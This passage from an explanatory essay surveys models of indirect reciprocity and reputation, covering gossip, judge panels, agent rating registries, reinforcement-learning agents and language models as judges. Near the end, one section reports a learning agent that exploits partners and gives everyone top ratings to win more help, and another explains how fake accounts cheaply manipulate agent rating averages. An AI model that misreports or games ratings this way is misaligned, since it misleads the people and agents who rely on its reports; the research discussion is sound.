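An agent that helps people regardless of their record would therefore spread such a mistake under stern judging. Under the standing or simple standing rules, observers who disagree about the person it helped would still agree about the agent.

The recovery times assume that a new act replaces the old reputation. But a published attack stays online after its target has helped somebody, and an agent that searches for the target's name before each reply will find it again. These models also assume that observers make mistakes independently, as when a chatbot invents a claim in one user's conversation, but an article can mislead thousands of readers at once. People in Hilbe and colleagues' model also can't talk to one another, although gossip can lead people to the same opinion.

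### From one person to a group

A wrong reputation can also spread to people who had nothing to do with the act. An agent that has read an attack on one Matplotlib maintainer may think less of the other maintainers.

The simplest version of this is an observer who keeps a single mark for a team of n people, set by whichever member acted last. Honest mistakes then do about as much damage as before. A wrong mark hurts n people instead of one, but it also lasts only about 1/n as long, because any of them can replace it. The incentive to help suffers more. If Ann refuses somebody, her team is bad until one of its members is next a donor, and in that time Ann is a recipient only 1/n times on average. Refusing saves her c and loses her b/n, so she does better to help only if

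$$n < \frac{b}{c} .$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, that limits the team to four members. In a larger team, most of the damage from Ann's refusal falls on her teammates. This is the earlier condition q > c/b with q = 1/n, as if donors had only a one-in-n chance of knowing what Ann herself had done.

Groups can come to think badly of each other even when nobody considers group membership. In Kessinger and colleagues' contest between two groups that both used stern judging, each group thought well of nearly all its own members but only about half of the other group's. Members of each group shared their opinions with one another, so each group behaved like a single observer, and two observers who use stern judging never settle a disagreement. The result looks like favouritism. Uchida and Sasaki mention several models that link indirect reciprocity to in-group favouritism, including one by Masuda (2012)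 based on the reputations of groups.

Sometimes a person has to treat a group as a whole, because a single act affects all its members. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, using a game in which k players can each pay 1 into a pot. The pot is multiplied by R, and all the players share it equally, whether or not they paid in. Each player treats the others as one recipient and considers that group good if the share of its members in good standing reaches a threshold. The player then decides whether to pay in using one of the leading eight, and observers judge the decision by their own opinion of the same group.

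The threshold determines how much harm a wrong opinion of one member can do. Suppose Ann faces a group of four people who all deserve a good reputation, and she independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking each one is bad. If she requires all four to be good, she will think badly of the group 34% of the time. If three are enough, she will do so 5% of the time, and if two are enough, less than 1%. But a low threshold can also protect refusers. If one good member is enough, three refusers can pass as good because they are in a group with one helper.

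One observer can consider the group good while another considers it bad, even if they disagree about only one or two of its members. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a player thinks well of three out of four partners and contributes. An observer has different opinions about two of the four, considers the group bad, and so thinks less of the player for contributing, even though the player did what the norm required.

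Wei and colleagues simulated populations with equal numbers of norm followers, unconditional helpers and refusers, all with fixed strategies. Followers could easily identify refusers when the threshold was low, but none of the eight norms reliably separated helpers from refusers when it was high. Under six of the norms, followers thought worst of one another at a moderate threshold, where small differences of opinion about members were most likely to change whether the group was judged good. The staying norm did steadily worse as the threshold rose, and under the judging norm hardly anyone was considered good once it reached 0.4.

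Unconditional helpers kept their good reputations at every threshold under standing, simple standing, the fourth norm and staying. These four norms also recover fastest from a single disagreement. Both results occur because a good donor can help a bad group and stay good. Under the other four norms, unconditional helpers lost their good reputations as the threshold rose.

Yet when people could change strategies, a moderate threshold led to the most cooperation, even though it was in the range where followers of most norms had the lowest opinion of one another. Wei and colleagues explain that followers of the norms could still screen out refusers at that threshold.

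## Ways to correct wrong reputations

In their 2021 paper, Schmid and colleagues found that forgiving more mostly made things worse under the leading eight with private assessment. Forgiveness is an obvious remedy to try, because the disagreements in the last section grew from small mistakes, and the right amount of forgiveness kept everyone helping under image scoring.

### Forgiving in private and in public

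Generosity can take two forms. With assessment generosity, an observer sometimes gives a good rating when the norm calls for a bad one. With action generosity, a donor sometimes helps when the norm calls for refusal, so people with a bad reputation still get some help, as they would under a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum amount.

In one simulation, a third of the population followed the standing norm, a third helped everybody and a third refused everybody. Observers misread 5% of acts, and generous followers forgave 5% of the time:

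| Followers of standing | Think badly of one another | Think well of refusers |
|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Generous judging | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Generous helping | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judging made both kinds of mistake more common. Suppose Dan privately forgives Frank, who never helps anyone. If Carla, who has no way of knowing this, refuses to help Frank, Dan judges her bad for refusing someone he now considers good. If Dan instead helps Frank but still considers him bad, everyone can see the help and nobody's opinion of Frank changes.

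Generous helping still has a drawback, because refusers receive some of the help. When people could switch strategies, refusers prevailed 66% of the time without generosity, 67% with generous helping and 79% with generous judging. Of the eight norms, only staying benefited from generosity, and only from generous helping. Cooperation under staying was highest when its followers helped in about 8% of the cases where they would normally refuse, but refusers still prevailed more than half the time.

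Schmid and colleagues explain that a generous follower of the leading eight gives up something to help, and may also get a bad mark from people who think badly of the recipient. A follower of generous scoring has only the first disadvantage, because help always earns a good mark. This explanation fits stern judging well, but not standing, under which helping a bad person also earns a good mark. Under standing, generosity instead makes it harder for followers to displace refusers.

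### Keeping a running score

A single mistake does less damage if it can't turn a good reputation into a bad one. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had each observer keep a score for everyone else, for example from −5 to 5. Observers still use one of the leading eight to decide whether an act was good or bad, but each judgment raises or lowers the donor's score by only one point. Anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good.

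Suppose an observer misreads 10% of the acts of someone who always helps good recipients. The observer will think badly of this person 10% of the time if only two reputations are possible, but only about 0.0002% of the time if scores run from −5 to 5.

In the simulations, four of the eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. Populations were also more likely to recover from a single disagreement, and recovered faster, than with good-or-bad reputations. Recovery time now grew in proportion to population size under all eight norms, whereas previously it had grown faster than that under four of them. Followers of the judging norm, who had previously ended up thinking badly of everybody, could now recognize one another as good.

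However, a long record protects only people who have one. Someone with a score of 5 stays good after five bad marks, while someone with a score of 0 turns bad after one. An agent that has never dealt with Shambaugh has no earlier good marks to weigh against the attack.

A good record can also let people refuse deliberately with little damage to their reputation. Suppose somebody refuses every third good recipient, and observers misread 5% of acts. Their score still rises more often than it falls, so observers think badly of them only about 2% of the time. At b = 5 and c = 1, they save 0.33 per turn as donor and lose about 0.12 as recipient. Schmid and colleagues tested the norms in competition with people who always help and people who always refuse, neither of whom exploits a good record in this way.

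They also assumed that everyone uses the same scale and the same threshold. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* adds that tracking finely graded reputations would overburden people. This burden matters less for software with a database, but two companies' agents could still disagree about how low a score has to be before they refuse help.

### Judging donors by what they believed

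The software company's agent refused Shambaugh because it believed the attack on him. An observer who knows the attack is false could still excuse the refusal because the agent thought it was refusing a bad person. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models this as a probability E that the observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of their own.

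If Dan had done this when Carla helped Ben, he would have approved of her, and his mistake about Ben wouldn't have spread. When E is 1, the model gives the same results as public assessment, although people may still disagree about one another.

Which norm produces the most cooperation depends on the level of empathy, E. In simulations with 100 people, stern judging did best when E was high. Image scoring did best when E was close to zero, because it never uses anyone's opinion of the recipient. Shunning did worst throughout.

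People can also learn to take the donor's view by copying those who do well, but only if observers already do so often enough. Under shunning, with b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 2%, the formula of Radzvilavicius and colleagues gives a threshold of about 19%. If observers take the donor's view more often than that, the habit spreads until everyone does it all the time. Otherwise, it dies out and refusers take over.

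The remedy protects the company's reputation after the refusal but doesn't correct the original mistake, so Shambaugh still doesn't get his hour. It also depends on finding out what the donor believed. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, point out that this takes mental effort and that people don't always guess right. A donor who wants to avoid helping could also lie and claim to think badly of every recipient, and an empathetic observer would excuse every refusal.

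### Declining to judge

Under the Staying rule of Sasaki and colleagues, an observer who thinks badly of the recipient doesn't judge the donor. They argue that this also makes a reputation system less work to run, because observers have fewer acts to assess. The more recipients observers think badly of, the more work the rule saves, so it saves little when nearly everyone has a good reputation.

They modelled Staying only with shared opinions. In the last section, Staying led to no more good opinions than image scoring did under private assessment. Declining to judge can also preserve a mistake. Suppose an observer wrongly thinks badly of both Shambaugh and the software company. If the company helps Shambaugh, the observer ignores the help and keeps the wrong opinion of the company.

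### Gossip

People can also reduce disagreements by talking to one another. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization (2024)* describes a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which people watch donors, judge them privately and then gossip before the next round of meetings. With no gossip, the model is private assessment, and with endless gossip it becomes public assessment. Kawakatsu and colleagues derived a critical amount of gossip between these extremes.

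A simple calculation for stern judging shows why there should be a threshold. Leave errors aside, and suppose that a share a of observers agrees with Ann that Ben is good. If she helps him, those observers mark her good and the others mark her bad. If she refuses him, the marks are reversed. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good mark by a − (1 − a), and it benefits her only if

$$(2a - 1)\,b > c .$$

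At b = 5 and c = 1, more than 60% of observers have to agree with her. Under stern judging, 50% agree when observers assess privately, so gossip has to raise agreement by more than 10 percentage points.

People can come to agree about someone without finding out the truth, because copying alone doesn't favour the correct opinion. Suppose 60% of observers think well of Shambaugh, and every observer now and then copies the opinion of someone picked at random. They will eventually all agree, with a 60% chance that they all think well of him and a 40% chance that they all think badly of him.

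People may also gossip dishonestly. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists how gossip can support cooperation despite false reports as one of the field's unsolved problems. The main finding of *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* is stated in its title. Gossip based on MJ Rathbun's article would fit that condition poorly.

### A panel that publishes one verdict

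Instead of waiting for gossip to settle, a community can appoint judges and act on their verdict. Credit bureaus and shopping sites do something similar. In the 2021 model of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, a panel of Q judges rates everyone. Each judge watches one randomly chosen act by a person and applies the norm. A strict panel calls the person good only if all the judges approve, while a tolerant panel needs just one. If each judge approves with probability g, the chance of a good verdict is

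$$g^Q \ \text{(strict)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - (1-g)^Q \ \text{(tolerant)} .$$

Earlier models of public assessment amount to a panel with one judge. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that panels with more than one judge always did better, and that two judges were typically enough. Strict panels led to the most cooperation under stern judging and simple standing, while tolerant panels did so under image scoring and shunning.

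Under image scoring, with discriminators only and both error rates at 2%, 34% of people are in good standing when there is a single judge, compared with 99.8% when there is a tolerant panel of two. If one judge saw Ann refuse Ben, the other probably saw her help somebody else. Refusing a bad person therefore hardly affects Ann's reputation, which removes most of the temptation to help everybody.

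But the panel forgives refusals of good people in the same way. By the same formulas, with b = 5 and c = 1, somebody who refuses up to about one in seven good recipients does better than somebody who helps them all. The results don't show this weakness because people in the model follow the verdict, help everybody or refuse everybody.

### Who follows the verdict

People could ignore the panel and keep judging for themselves. Radzvilavicius and colleagues tested whether they would by putting one person who followed the panel into a population of 50 discriminators, where everyone else relied on their own opinions. People copied those who earned more.

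Under stern judging, the first follower of a tolerant panel does badly. The panel judges most people good, so the follower helps most people, but half of the others think the recipients were bad and disapprove. The first follower of a strict panel does better. The panel judges most people bad at first, so the follower rarely gives anything up to help others and still keeps a good reputation with half the population. As more people follow the panel, their opinions converge and cooperation rises.

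Under image scoring, a tolerant panel with at least two judges attracts followers, while a single judge offers no advantage over private judgement. Under simple standing, a large panel attracts followers unless it is extremely strict. People who already see things from the donor's point of view usually gain less from following a panel.

Once everyone follows the panel, a person who goes back to private judgement does worse, at least under the combinations of norm and panel that attract followers. That person will sometimes refuse to help someone the panel calls good, and will then lose everyone else's help. This keeps people following the panel, but it would also discourage anyone who spotted one of its mistakes from acting on it.

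### Biased and corrupt judges

Radzvilavicius and colleagues don't model bias, but its effects follow from the voting rules. A strict panel calls someone good only if every judge does, so one judge who marks every member of a group bad gives the whole group a bad verdict. A corrupt judge on a strict panel can also ruin anyone who doesn't pay. A tolerant panel needs only one good vote, so one biased judge can't condemn a group alone, but one corrupt judge can sell anyone a good reputation.

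They do make a rough calculation about bribes. Suppose N people each pay a tax T per round, which the Q judges share, and a corrupt judge loses this income if caught. If the chance of being caught is p, they say that a judge will turn down a bribe B as long as

$$(1-p)\,B < \frac{NT}{Q} .$$

This looks too optimistic, because it implies that a judge who can never be caught would still turn down a bribe smaller than their salary. If corrupt judges keep their salary unless somebody catches them, the right side should be pNT/Q. With 100 people, two judges, a tax of 1 and a 10% chance of being caught, the highest bribe a judge would turn down falls from about 56 to about 6. A refuser would pay up to 5 a round for a good verdict, so two refusers could bribe a judge by pooling their money.

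More judges also help less if they rely on the same sources. Suppose an article has a 10% chance of misleading each judge. If two judges on a tolerant panel decide independently, it misleads both only 1% of the time. If they always reach the same opinion, as copies of one AI model might, it misleads both 10% of the time.

### What agreement costs

If 40% of agents believe the attack on Shambaugh and each keeps its own opinion, he can still get help from the other 60%. If they all rely on one record and it is wrong, he can't get help from any of them. An agent that never helps him can't find out from its own dealings that the record is wrong.

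A refuser also gains more by falsifying a shared record than by fooling one private observer. In a town of a hundred people, fooling one observer gains the refuser about 0.05 a round, because that observer will be the donor in about one of every hundred requests. Falsifying a record that everyone uses gains the refuser 5 a round. The benefit of a shared record therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to falsify.

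### Ratings for AI agents at less than a cent

AI agents that buy services from one another already have such records. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of agents and their ratings on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites alarming figures from that study.

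| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no other feedback | Median cost of raising a score to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since a platform might fund accounts for many separate users. But in the largest groups, reviewers also went from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

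The registry doesn't check whether a reviewer has ever dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but can open a second account to do so.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. To move an average from m to τ when there are already n ratings, an attacker submits

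$$(n+1)\,\tau - n\,m .$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but it would hardly help most agents, because they have so few ratings that one low rating can still pull down their average. For example, a single zero lowers the average of an agent with four perfect ratings from 100 to 80. On Base, the median agent had received only 70 cents in payments, but that is still 259 times what it costs to manipulate its score.

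Manipulation didn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anybody lost money as a result. The standard's designers never meant people to rely on the plain average. They expected other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet.

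### Making false ratings harder

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with the median, limiting how much each reviewer or funder can contribute, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. The median alone wouldn't be enough, because it withstands false ratings only when they are a minority, and flagged reviewers supplied 93% of the feedback on Base and 96% on BNB Smart Chain.

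Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive, but it would also exclude some true ones. Someone an agent turned away has no payment to show, so the registry would record bad service but not refusals to help, which are the main thing observers need to know about in indirect reciprocity.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving up the single score. In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to agents it knows, and a client can pay a stranger only through a chain of these links. In their example, two links of 10 each connect honest agents to a group of fake accounts. Honest clients can't have more than 20 at risk with the group at once, no matter how many accounts it creates or how highly those accounts rate one another. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, losses stayed within the limit.

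This protection has drawbacks. Authorizing a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, and a new provider has to pay a fee for its first link. Clients also no longer share one verdict on a provider, who may be acceptable to one client and out of reach for another. Each payment ties up some of the trust along its path until good feedback releases it. Bad feedback uses up that trust permanently, so a false complaint does as much lasting damage as a true one.

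## Reinforcement-learning agents that condition help on reputation

Rating registries matter only if agents act on the ratings. A programmer could write the discriminator's rule into an agent, or the agent could learn from its own rewards whom to help, as Geng and colleagues' agents did. By their condition, helping benefits an agent when γq > c/b, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover this.

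### Why reputation is hard to learn from reward

Suppose Ann is a learning agent. She helps Carla and immediately gets a reward of −1. Carla speaks well of her, Ben hears about it, and later he helps Ann, which gives her a reward of 5. By then Ann has met several other people, and nothing about the second reward connects it to Carla. Ben might have helped anyway. Helping therefore brings a certain, immediate penalty and a later reward that is hard to trace back to it.

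The credit-assignment problem is working out which earlier act earned a reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially hard form of it. Ann's help changes her reputation, which changes how Ben treats her. Others then judge Ben for how he treated her, which changes his reputation and how people treat him, and so on through the group. Some of these effects eventually come back to Ann.

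Q-learning, the method Geng and colleagues mainly used, passes value back one step at a time, from the situation an agent reaches to the act that led there. Ann can learn this way to help for the sake of her reputation only if she observes whether it is good or bad, and if other agents already treat good and bad reputations differently. Early in training, all agents act more or less at random, so a good reputation brings Ann no benefit and helping only lowers her payoff.

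### Learners that settled on refusing everyone

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learning agents could overcome this. Ten agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes, and each decided whether to help the other. A central judge applied stern judging and almost never made a mistake.

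The agents mostly learned to refuse help to everyone. With b = 5 and c = 1, they did little better than under a rule that rated everybody bad. Even with b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. A model in which agents copy successful neighbours predicted about 70% cooperation at b = 5.

Helping was stable in this game because the agents gave the next meeting a weight of γ = 0.99 and reputations were public, which put γq far above the required 0.2. But refusing everyone was also stable, and the agents reached that equilibrium first.

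The agents also had to agree on what the labels meant. To a learning agent, "good" and "bad" are just 1 and 0. Under stern judging, a population that helps everyone labelled 0 and refuses everyone labelled 1 also ends up cooperating, with nearly everybody labelled 0. Problems arise when some agents learn one meaning and others learn the opposite.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to replace some of the learners with fixed discriminators, and two in ten were enough to get the rest to cooperate. The learners became discriminators instead of helping everybody, because under stern judging, helping a bad agent would have given them a bad reputation. The second was an "introspection" bonus, based on how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself. An agent that refuses everyone does badly against its copy, so the bonus favours helping. The bonus alone raised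 cooperation to 75% at most, because it didn't determine which label meant "good". Combining 5% fixed discriminators with a moderate bonus raised cooperation to at least 90%.

The agents cooperated much less when they also had to learn how to judge. A randomly chosen agent assessed each meeting and got no reward for judging well. Without remedies, cooperation never started. With half the population fixed as discriminators, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time, and adding the bonus raised this to 80%. They then usually settled on image scoring. Anastassacos and colleagues call the result a stable equilibrium, but under image scoring a self-interested agent gains nothing by refusing bad recipients. I suspect the fixed agents and the bonus kept it stable.

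Geng and colleagues have since reported better results. With the norm fixed, their agents could start by refusing everyone and still learn the action rule of any of the leading eight. One reason may be the amount of experience used in each update, because they found that small batches make learning more erratic, which helps agents escape mutual refusal.

### Tracing the effects of a gift

Lin and colleagues gave their agent a way to calculate how its actions would affect its reputation and later rewards. In their game, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. The donor loses c times the gift, and the recipient gains b times the gift. The recipient then publishes a report on the donor, scored from 0 to 1. The donor's reputation is a summary of such reports, such as their average. The learning agent has one neural network that chooses gifts and another that writes reports. It is trained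 only to maximize its own reward, with no built-in rule that a report of 1 means "good".

In a small demonstration with three untrained agents, b = 2 and c = 1, the meetings went like this:

| Meeting | Gift | Recipient's report on the donor | Effect on Ann's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gives to Carla | 0.503 | 0.393 | −0.503 |
| Ben gives to Ann | 0.559 | 0.466 | +1.118 |
| Ann gives to Ben | 0.500 | 0.556 | −0.500 |

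Ben chose his gift after reading Carla's report on Ann, so Ann's gift to Carla affected what she got from Ben. Write a for Ann's first gift, σ for Carla's report, s for Ann's reputation and a′ for Ben's gift. Leaving aside the last meeting, a slightly larger first gift changes Ann's total reward at the rate

$$-c \;+\; b \cdot \frac{\partial a'}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma} \cdot \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a} .$$

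From right to left, the fractions measure how much Ann's gift improves Carla's report, how much the report improves Ann's reputation, and how much Ann's reputation increases Ben's gift. If any of them is zero, Ann only loses by giving.

Suppose, as before, that a gift is worth five times as much to the recipient as the donor gives up. Suppose also that reports rise one for one with gifts, a reputation is the average of the last four reports, and donors' gifts rise one for one with the recipient's reputation. If Ann gives 0.1 more, her reputation rises by 0.025. The next donor then gives her 0.025 more, which is worth 0.125 to her. After one meeting she has already gained more than she gave up, and the report will count toward her reputation for several more.

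In a larger group the effects branch. Lin and colleagues write the total effect of agent i's reputation on agent j's as

$$\frac{d s_j}{d s_i} = \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial s_i} + \sum_{k \neq i,j} \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial s_k} \cdot \frac{d s_k}{d s_i} .$$

The first term is the direct effect, in which j gives i more because i has a better reputation, and i then reports on j. The sum adds every route that passes through a third agent k. The software that trains neural networks can add up these routes in a single backward pass from the final reward, without anyone having to list them. In the demonstration, Lin and colleagues changed one number in Ann's network slightly and reran the three meetings. The change in her reward differed from the calculated prediction by 1%.

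### Learning how others respond

This calculation depends on how Carla reports and how Ben gives, which a real agent can't look up. Lin and colleagues' agent therefore trains small neural networks to imitate how the others give and report, using only what it has observed. It replays recorded sequences of meetings with these imitations in place of the real agents, and adjusts its own networks to earn more in the replay. It then returns to the real game for more data.

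The imitations are limited by the behaviour the agent has seen. When it had to learn whom to help among stern judges, it at first saw too little of how they treated agents with unusual records, and only one run in three produced a policy that told recipients apart. Lin and colleagues raised this to seven runs in ten, mainly by having the agent first play 100 episodes in which it gave at random. With human partners, the agent would have to help or refuse people at random for a while to see what happened. The replay also overestimated the agent's reward in this test, by about 1 per meeting when the actual reward was around 3.

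### What the 99% measures

The best-known result comes from a group of one learner and two partners, with b = 10 and c = 1. One partner never gives. The other gives more when the average of its own reputation and the recipient's is higher, giving half the maximum at an average of 0.5 and 88% at 0.7. Both partners write reports using the simple standing rule. To do well, the learner has to maintain its own reputation and give the cooperative partner good reports.

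The learner earns (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25 per meeting if it and the cooperative partner help each other fully and it refuses the defector. Lin and colleagues use this as their reference for full cooperation. Their agent averaged 2.225 over 20 runs, or 99% of the reference, and in every run both its gifts and its reports depended on which partner it was dealing with. An agent that also helped the defector could have earned at most 2.0, because that help lowers the payoff by 0.25.

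Three standard methods that learn from sampled rewards earned between 69% and 80%. In every run, they ended up treating all recipients alike. The paper's main text says they almost never gave, but its appendix says they gave to everyone. The payoffs fit either description. Lin and colleagues trained only one of the methods for longer, and it didn't help.

They conclude that the gain comes from calculating effects through the reputation chain and not from modelling the other agents. But none of the methods they compared theirs with had learned models of the other agents. To separate the two explanations, they would need a competitor that practised against the same learned models and learned from the rewards it sampled there.

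The 99% result also depends on agents meeting the same two partners repeatedly. When each agent was the donor to each of the others only once per episode, the result fell to 80%, compared with 62% to 69% for the standard methods. In most runs the agent still chose its gifts according to reputation, but in every run its reports became constant. This version is closer to indirect reciprocity among strangers, although with three agents Ann still meets Ben twice, once as donor and once as recipient.

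In larger groups of stern judges, with 5 to 30 agents, the learner instead helped everyone and earned 93% to 95% of the reference. Nearly all recipients were in good standing, so it had little to gain from telling them apart. The discriminators in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations were in a similar position when they had nobody left to refuse.

In all these tests, the other agents followed fixed rules. Lin and colleagues asked whether a single newcomer could learn its best response to an established population, and it mostly could. This doesn't show that a population of such learners would arrive at simple standing or stern judging, which the 2021 agents failed to do.

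A best response can also be inconsiderate. In a version where both players choose at the same time whether to help or refuse, the learner scored 3.62 per round against stern judges by sometimes exploiting partners in good standing. Mutual help gives each player only 3. When its partners gave in proportion to reputation and reported honestly, the learner gave everyone the highest rating, whatever they had done. A self-interested agent writes whatever reports bring it more help, so other agents can't assume its reports are accurate.

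### Rewarding a good reputation directly

Other researchers avoid the credit-assignment problem by making a good reputation rewarding in itself. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did this in a video game called Clean Up. Five players collect apples that grow back only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a nearby river. When people played it, they collected about 372 apples each if everybody cleaned and about 110 each if nobody did. A player who didn't clean while the other four did collected about 466.

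The artificial agents got a point for each apple and lost points for cleaning less than the group average. They also lost points for cleaning more than average, but only about a fifteenth as many. McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents that could track everyone's contributions and another 120 that could see only what happened nearby. They also had 120 people play in groups of five, sometimes with distinct avatars and visible contributions and sometimes with identical avatars and hidden contributions.

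People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. The model also predicted that people would take turns at the river instead of each keeping to a patch of it. McKee and colleagues chose the penalties themselves and then compared the agents' behaviour with people's, so the agreement is a real test of the model. But it tests a concern for one's own reputation, because the reward had no term for treating others according to theirs.

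*Bottom-up reputation promotes cooperation with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar concern into a method called LR2. According to Lin and colleagues, who compared LR2 with their own method, the published code adds four times an agent's own reputation to its reward by default, and half of each new reputation comes from its neighbours' latest assessments. If assessments run from 0 to 1, a change from the worst to the best immediately adds 2 points to the reward, more than the 1 point that helping takes away in our examples. Such an agent would gain by helping even if nobody treated reputable agents any better. Lin and colleagues object that the method assumes what it is meant to show, that a good reputation is beneficial. The objection matters less to a designer who only wants agents to cooperate.

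*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2023) addresses how agents learn to judge. According to Lin and colleagues, its agents learned what their group disapproves of by using publicly visible punishments as shared examples. This could help with the problem that the 2021 agents earned no reward for judging, but it requires a group that already punishes in public.

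### Refusing out of self-interest or out of lower concern

An agent might refuse to help Shambaugh because of his record for two different reasons. It may be self-interested and have learned that refusing people like him benefits it, or its designer may have given it a weight w on each person's welfare that falls with that person's reputation. Researchers have tested self-interested agents in simulations. None of the studies in this section made an agent's concern for others depend on their reputation, and none had an agent decide how much to help a human. McKee and colleagues' human participants played only with one another.

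The two motives can also be combined, and then they may conflict. Suppose an agent weighs a bad recipient's welfare by w and also values its own future rewards, and everyone else is a discriminator. Helping costs c and adds wb to its objective. It also changes the agent's reputation, and a good reputation instead of a bad one is worth γqb. The agent therefore helps under these conditions:

| Assessment rule | Helps a bad recipient if | With c/b = 0.2 and γq = 0.5 |
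|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | w > c/b − γq | w > −0.3 |
| Simple standing | w > c/b | w > 0.2 |
| Stern judging | w > c/b + γq | w > 0.7 |

An agent with a weight of 0.5 on everyone would help Shambaugh under simple standing but refuse him under stern judging, though it cares about him equally in both cases. Under image scoring, even an agent with no concern for him would help. A designer who wants an agent to help people whatever their record therefore can't rely on equal weights alone, because the agent must also have little to lose when others see it help them.

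Observing whom an agent refuses therefore doesn't show why it refuses them. An experimenter could learn more by letting the agent choose when nobody else will ever find out what it did. A purely self-interested agent that knew it was unobserved would refuse everybody. An agent with weights of 0.5 for people in good standing and 0.1 for people in bad standing would still help the first group and refuse the second.

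## Language models as judges and sources of reputation

The learning agents in the last section started with no definition of "good", and those that had to judge others earned no reward for judging well. Language models, by contrast, have been trained on huge amounts of text in which people praise, blame and excuse one another, so a model can rate Ann for refusing Ben without further training. If many people rely on such ratings, they are all using the model's assessment rule.

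### From 43,200 answers to a norm

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, worked out which rules 21 language models apply. Each prompt named two people and told the model that it already had a good or bad opinion of one of them, the recipient. The other person then helped or didn't help, and the model had to call that person "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five wordings, nine situations, both opinions of the recipient, both acts and every ordered pair of 16 first names:

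$$5 \times 9 \times 2 \times 2 \times (16 \times 15) = 43{,}200 .$$

The situations ranged from no context at all to a recipient who needed money to eat.

This gives 10,800 prompts for each of the four combinations of the recipient's reputation and the donor's act. An answer counts as 1 if it is "good", 0 if it is "bad" and 0.5 if it is "neutral", and the average is the model's probability of giving a good mark. A model's norm is therefore four of these probabilities, one for each combination. Under perfect simple standing, they would be 1 for helping a good recipient, 0 for refusing to help one, and 1 for either act towards a bad recipient.

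Some answers didn't fit this scheme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the prompt didn't mention what helping would cost. Llama 2 13B often wrote long explanations containing both words. The researchers left these answers out, so the averages for these models cover only their clear verdicts. Declining to judge may itself be a verdict, since people in the experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues were neutral about donors who refused to help a bad recipient.

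### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

The models nearly all agree about how to treat good recipients. Nineteen of them approved of helping a good recipient practically every time, Gemma 2 27B did so 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 85%. All except Llama 2 7B usually disapproved of refusing one. They disagree about bad recipients:

| Model | Approves of refusing a good recipient | Approves of helping a bad recipient | Approves of refusing a bad recipient | Gain from helping a bad recipient (points) |
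|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | 97 |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 98% | 11% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 100% | 21% | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14% | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6% | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 100% | 31% | 69 |
| Mistral Large | 2% | 99% | 36% | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 61% | 1% | 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 99% | 50% | 50 |
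| Phi-4 | 3% | 100% | 53% | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 100% | 53% | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 97% | 73% | 24 |
| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% | 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% | 15 |
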